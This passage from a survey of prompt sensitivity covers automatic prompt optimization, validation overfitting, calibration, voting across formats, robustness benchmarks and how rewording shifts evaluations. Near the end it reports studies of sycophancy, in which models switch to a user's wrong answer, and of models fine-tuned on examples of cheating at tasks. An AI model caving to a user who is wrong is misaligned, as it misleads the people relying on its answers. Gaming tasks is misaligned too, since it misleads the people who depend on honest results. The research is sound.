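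Salah and Muneer ran their own test with Grok-4.1, a model from xAI whose reasoning users can switch on or off. They gave it 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures, with and without the line "Solve this step by step". With reasoning on, the number of problems solved was:

| Temperature | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
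| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 87 of 156 | 85 of 156 |

The study concludes that users should tune the temperature and the prompt together. But the scores differed by only two or three problems, and the study ran each setting only once, so the results are just as consistent with the instruction having no effect. Turning on the model's own reasoning raised accuracy far more, from 7% to 55% across all the settings.

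Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's guide recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts with its reasoning models, and that DeepSeek evaluates its own reasoning models without examples out of concern that they may hurt performance. A sensible first prompt for a reasoning model states the task and the answer format without telling the model how to reach the answer.

### Letting a program search

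In automatic prompt optimization, a program proposes prompts, scores them on questions with known answers and keeps the best. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early example from 2022, had a language model write many candidate instructions and selected the highest-scoring. It did not use the model's mistakes to write new instructions.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, does use the mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, describe one cycle:

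1. The program picks a prompt from its pool.
2. It runs the model with that prompt on a small batch of training questions, such as five.
3. A second language model reads the questions, responses and feedback, and rewrites the prompt to address the failures.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, it scores the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

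When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Until then, it also keeps prompts that do best on particular questions. Suppose prompt A solves three of four validation questions and prompt B solves only the one A misses. B's average is much lower, but it may contain a useful instruction that A lacks, so the program keeps B as a possible starting point for later revisions. Each revision builds on an earlier prompt, so useful instructions can accumulate.

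Giummarra and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts for two reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The search started from a one-line prompt asking for the answer in a box. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first successful revision told the model to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The next added a rule for writing multiple-choice answers. On 250 new problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B.

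The DeepSeek gain seems to have come from better-presented answers. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 problems the model got right only with the new prompt. In 12 cases, the original response reached its length limit without giving a readable answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a form the scoring program didn't accept. They found no case where the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics. The improvement is useful to someone who needs finished answers in a fixed format, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. They didn't report a similar breakdown for Qwen, so the source of its larger gain is less clear.

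GEPA did not help either model on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several paragraphs. DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen the search returned the original one-line prompt. A prompt that Giummarra and colleagues wrote by hand scored about 2 points lower than the one-line prompt on both models.

Another approach is to train a model to write prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model that reads ten marked attempts by another model and writes one reusable prompt. The reward is the other model's accuracy with that prompt. On a set of puzzles called Enigmata, average accuracy was 51.6% with the trained model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained model also beat GEPA on Enigmata and a second benchmark, but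 on a planning test its prompts gave 46.6%, against 50.8% for GEPA's and 58.1% for Claude Opus 5's. The model answering the questions ran at low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks where more reasoning helps, so the results may overstate how much a better prompt helps a model already reasoning at full effort.

### Why a search needs held-out questions

A prompt can score well because it is good or because it happened to suit the questions used to choose it. The more prompts a program tries, the more likely it is that the winner was lucky. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a rough formula:

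expected gain from luck ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of candidates, n is the number of validation questions, and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in score between the new prompt and the old one. In DeepSeek's HotpotQA search, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The observed validation gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on new questions. On MATH-500, the formula gives 3.4 points. The observed gain was 6.0 points, and the improvement carried over to new questions. The formula is only a guide because it treats the candidates as independent, and revisions of the same prompt tend to be alike.

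SkillOpt, a related program that edits a document of instructions and accepts an edit only if it improves the score on a selection set, produced the worst reversal. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the selection score rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the score on new questions fell from 82.2% to 78.9%. With DeepSeek, an accepted edit encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". It helped on a few selection questions but lowered the score on new ones by 6.2 points.

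An automatic prompt search needs three separate sets of questions: one to supply failures to the model that rewrites the prompt, one to choose between candidates, and a held-out set to test the final prompt. Anyone who uses the held-out results to make further changes needs a new held-out set, because the old one has become part of the search.

The choice of failures used to revise a prompt also affects the result. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a revision based on a few failures applies to every question, so it can fix those failures but make the answers to other questions worse. Their version of GEPA replaces at most one question in each batch with one that targets a known weakness of the prompt. On six benchmarks, it reached higher average validation scores than ordinary GEPA with the same budget.

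Searches also tend to make prompts longer. For Qwen on MATH-500, the optimized prompt raised the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. Responses became shorter, but total token use rose by 63%. Adding rules also eventually backfires. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules to follow at once, such as required words and paragraph counts. With 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all.

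### Moving a prompt to another model

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA to optimize prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried the same prompts on three other models. One task was to write algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The percentages of correct proofs were:

| Model | Detailed hand-written prompt | Prompt before optimization | Prompt after optimization |
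|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.2 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| GLM 5 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts rely on habits of a particular model and do not transfer reliably. The optimized prompt scored lower than the hand-written one on GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, every score in the study is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had only 36 problems. If so, the two prompts differed by a single problem on each of those models. The largest improvement from optimization was on GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the search. The results support checking a prompt again on each new model, but they are too noisy to show that optimization usually makes a prompt specific to one model.

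Singhal and colleagues found better transfer. Their prompt writer also improved the results of models from other families and of one six times larger than the model it was trained with. But they measured improvement over a nearly empty prompt, which is easier to beat than a detailed hand-written one. General advice about a task could help many models without being the best prompt for any of them. When switching models, it is therefore worth testing the old prompt against a short, plain one on held-out questions before running another search.

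## Reducing sensitivity, and whether newer models are more robust

Users can make answers less sensitive to the prompt without changing the model, either by correcting its answer probabilities or by combining its answers to several prompts. Developers can also train the model on many versions of each prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues compared these approaches on the same eight open models and 52 tasks they used to test scoring methods. Their baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. They counted a method as an improvement for a model if it significantly reduced the average spread across ten formats.

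### Calibration

A prompt's format can make a model favour one answer whatever the question is. Calibration estimates this bias and subtracts it. An early version gave the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treated any preference among the answers as bias. Batch Calibration, the version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, uses a batch of real questions and doesn't need their correct answers:

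1. For every question x in the batch, record log p(y | x), the log probability of each possible answer y.
2. Average these values over the batch to get the bias b(y) toward each answer.
3. For each question, choose the answer with the highest log p(y | x) − b(y).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, and gives the rest to "no". Without calibration, it answers "yes" to both. The average log probability across the two questions is −0.31 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no". Calibration subtracts these averages, after which "yes" still scores higher on the first question (0.20 to −0.69), but "no" scores higher on the second (0.69 to −0.20). If another format favoured "yes" more strongly, but by the same amount on every question, calibration would remove the difference and give the same answers.

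Batch Calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. However, it pushes the answers toward an even split. If the correct answer to both questions in the example were "yes", calibration would have introduced an error. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this weakness by removing examples from each dataset until one answer was correct 90% of the time. They then ranked five methods, including the ordinary prompt, using a measure suited to unbalanced data. Batch Calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. The method is therefore a poor choice for tasks such as fraud detection, where nearly all cases have the same answer, unless the user can estimate the true proportions and correct for them. It also requires a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities.

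### Voting across formats

Another remedy is to ask the same question in several formats and average the probabilities of each answer. This reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can pull the average toward a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three formats give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the wrong answer wins. In a majority vote, each format gets one vote, so the correct answer wins two to one.

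Voting needs only the answers themselves, so it also works with commercial services that hide their probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, and ran two small open models without voting for comparison:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average spread (points) | Average spread with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not tested |
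| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so the benefit was steadier scores. Each format needs its own call to the model, so voting over more formats takes more compute. Self-consistency also takes several calls, but it repeats a single prompt, so it can't cancel a bias that comes from that prompt's format.

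The two larger models were much steadier than the small ones even without voting. GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points is close to the 3.4 that chance alone produced in the earlier example with ten equally good formats and 1,000 questions. But on some tasks the larger models' spreads reached 8 to 10 points, which is more than such chance variation can explain.

### Training on many phrasings

Calibration and voting don't change the model, so the sensitivity returns when the user stops applying them. Training could in principle remove it permanently. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that each appeared in several formats, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary prompt, as expected from training on labelled data, but the spread across formats fell significantly on only one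 of the eight models and rose on another. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt. The researchers also added a penalty for differences in answer probabilities between two formats of the same example, but this gave larger spreads and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

A possible reason is that training on different phrasings pushes the model's weights in different directions. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which here means a list of the changes to each weight that would make the correct answer more likely. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings of the same task produced changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these changes partly cancel. If three phrasings produce changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1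 to one weight, the average change is 0.20, whereas the average size is 0.27. Across all the weights, cancellation removed about a fifth of the total size.

Sadrieh developed two methods that avoid the cancellation. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest changes, finds the direction in which most phrasings move each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, the result would be +0.35. Prompt-DARE instead discards changes at random, enlarges the remaining ones to compensate, and then averages only those in the majority direction. In models where training updated all the weights, both methods nearly halved the per-example variance (how much the result on a single example varies between phrasings) with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on many phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance.

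The drop in variance is better evidence for Sadrieh's explanation than the 57% figure, because opposite signs are common even by chance. Four random numbers would include both signs about 88% of the time. Large studies that Sadrieh cites also give some reason for caution about the methods themselves. In these studies of models trained on several tasks at once, properly tuned ordinary training did as well as special ways of combining gradients.

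Sadrieh also found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the per-example variability came from phrasings that helped on some examples and hurt on others, and on two tasks the share was over 70%. Switching to the phrasing with the best average score can't remove that part of the variation. Because a phrasing's effect varies by example, a method can also steady individual answers without much effect on the spread between average scores. Sadrieh's success therefore does not contradict the disappointing results with LoRA.

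### How much newer models lose when a question is altered

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive to format than the small open models, but format is only one kind of change. Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range in Brittlebench, using six multiple-choice benchmarks and no solved examples. They sorted the changes into four groups:

- **Word-level noise:** typos, deleted function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
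- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
- **Added text:** material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new wording written by GPT-4o.

For each group, they measured how far accuracy fell from the original questions to the worst-scoring change in the group. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases | Average |
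|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

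Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models lose about as much accuracy as the open ones. This holds for word-level noise (damage to the words in the question), where the best and worst models are less than 3 points apart, but not for padding (meaningless characters around the question). Padding lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in the two commercial models and by 5 to 22 points in the open ones, and it accounts for much of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Models have therefore improved a lot at handling padding but little at handling word-level noise.

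Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues offer no specific explanation for that loss. They point out that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions clearer by putting them in more standard language, so rewording by real users could lower scores more.

Asking models to reason step by step improved accuracy much more than robustness. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 do this, its average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces fell from 2.79 points to 2.38. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the clean problems from 42% to 90%, but accuracy with reasoning was only 70% when the problems contained typos. Typos can make a model misread a word and then reason from a wrong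 premise.

Brittlebench probably overstates the typical loss from a harmless change. Each figure in the table comes from the worst change in its group, and the lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so run-to-run variation adds to the apparent losses. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and both commercial models now have successors.

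### Tests of more recent models

Some of those successors hold steady positions on simple factual questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 20 such questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each question in three versions, one neutral and two with different irrelevant cues. For example, the user asked whether goldfish have three-second memories, praising the model in one version and blaming it in another. Each model answered every version 20 times, and a judge model sorted the 60 answers to each question into groups that contradicted one another. Every model kept to one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20.

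Graham and colleagues used entropy to separate the effect of the cue from run-to-run variation:

H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

H(G) is the entropy of the positions when all 60 answers are pooled, H(G|V) is the average entropy among answers to the same version of the question, and I(G;V) is the variation added by combining the versions. For example, if a question has two versions and a model always answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it comes from the cue. If the model instead answers "yes" half the time to each version, the total is still 0.69, but none of it comes from the cue. Where answers varied appreciably, variation within a version was several times larger than the effect of the cue.

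However, the test was too easy to show a trend. Among its 16 models, even GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, which are small and much older than Claude Fable 5, held one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Most of the questions concern well-known misconceptions, and a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have counted as stable. Further training can also remove stability. Two versions of GPT-4.1 contradicted themselves on all 20 questions after Graham and colleagues fine-tuned one on insecure code and the other on examples of cheating at tasks.

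Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested paraphrases more directly in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a psychological survey of 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. Each model rated the original and paraphrased statements ten times each, and received four scores from 0 to 5 for each version. The 32 scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by 0.15 on average. This is strong evidence that the overall scores are stable, but weaker evidence about single answers, because each score averages at least five statements over ten runs and opposite shifts on individual statements could have cancelled out.

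On a second survey, Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same model chose different options. The rate averaged 13% and ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They shuffled the options each time, so these figures combine run-to-run variation with any effect of option order.

### Failures with other causes

Results were much less favorable in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, written in groups of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

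Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, even if wording has no effect on it. Faisal also explains that the related versions may change the objects or layout of a picture as well as the words, which can make a question harder or change its answer.

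Most of the remaining errors seem to be failures of vision, since 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models involved visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that all eight of the models it first covered failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in all three runs. An error that recurs across models and runs is more likely to come from a limit in the models' vision than from random sampling, and rewording the question may not help. The 85.8% figure matters to anyone who needs a system to be right every time, but it isn't a measure of prompt sensitivity.

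Romanou et al., Graham et al., and Lopez-Sola et al. did not test any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the newest models.

### Rewording safety evaluations

Evaluations of a model's behaviour can be more fragile than tests of knowledge, because the wording is often part of the pressure on the model. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong, in seven open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using six African languages. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user endorsed a wrong option, and the researchers recorded whether the model switched to it.

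In Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B switched in 70.8% of 48 cases. When the user's message was paraphrased, it switched in two cases (4.2%). The model always picked its most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the difference. The paraphrase may have been a weaker endorsement, and a small model's command of Twi may be poor. This is a single extreme result from one model in one language, but an evaluator using only one of the two messages would have reached a very different conclusion about the model depending on which one they used.

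In a larger experiment, Awuni and colleagues kept the questions in the African languages and wrote the user's follow-up in English. They compared a tentative suggestion with a firm assertion, using three sets of wording:

| Tentative wording | Firm wording | Increase in wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X" | "Correct answer: X" | 42.5 |
| "A possible answer is X" | "The correct answer is X" | 28.5 |
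| "Consider X as the candidate answer" | "Treat X as the correct answer" | 20.1 |

Firm wording increased switching in all three sets, but the size of the increase varied by a factor of two. The last firm version is also an instruction, so a model that follows it may not be deferring to the user's opinion.

Some follow-ups also asked the model to check the question independently. This request lowered the rate of wrong answers from 54.1% to 26.8% after a tentative suggestion, but only from 74.7% to 67.0% after a firm assertion. Adding such a request as a seemingly neutral precaution can therefore change how much sycophancy an evaluation measures, and the size of the change depends on how firmly the follow-up is worded.

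Other behavioural tests are less sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things a model chooses to protect, for example when rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased the prompts, and four other models answered 262 of the paraphrases four times each. None showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, so freer rewording might still have an effect.
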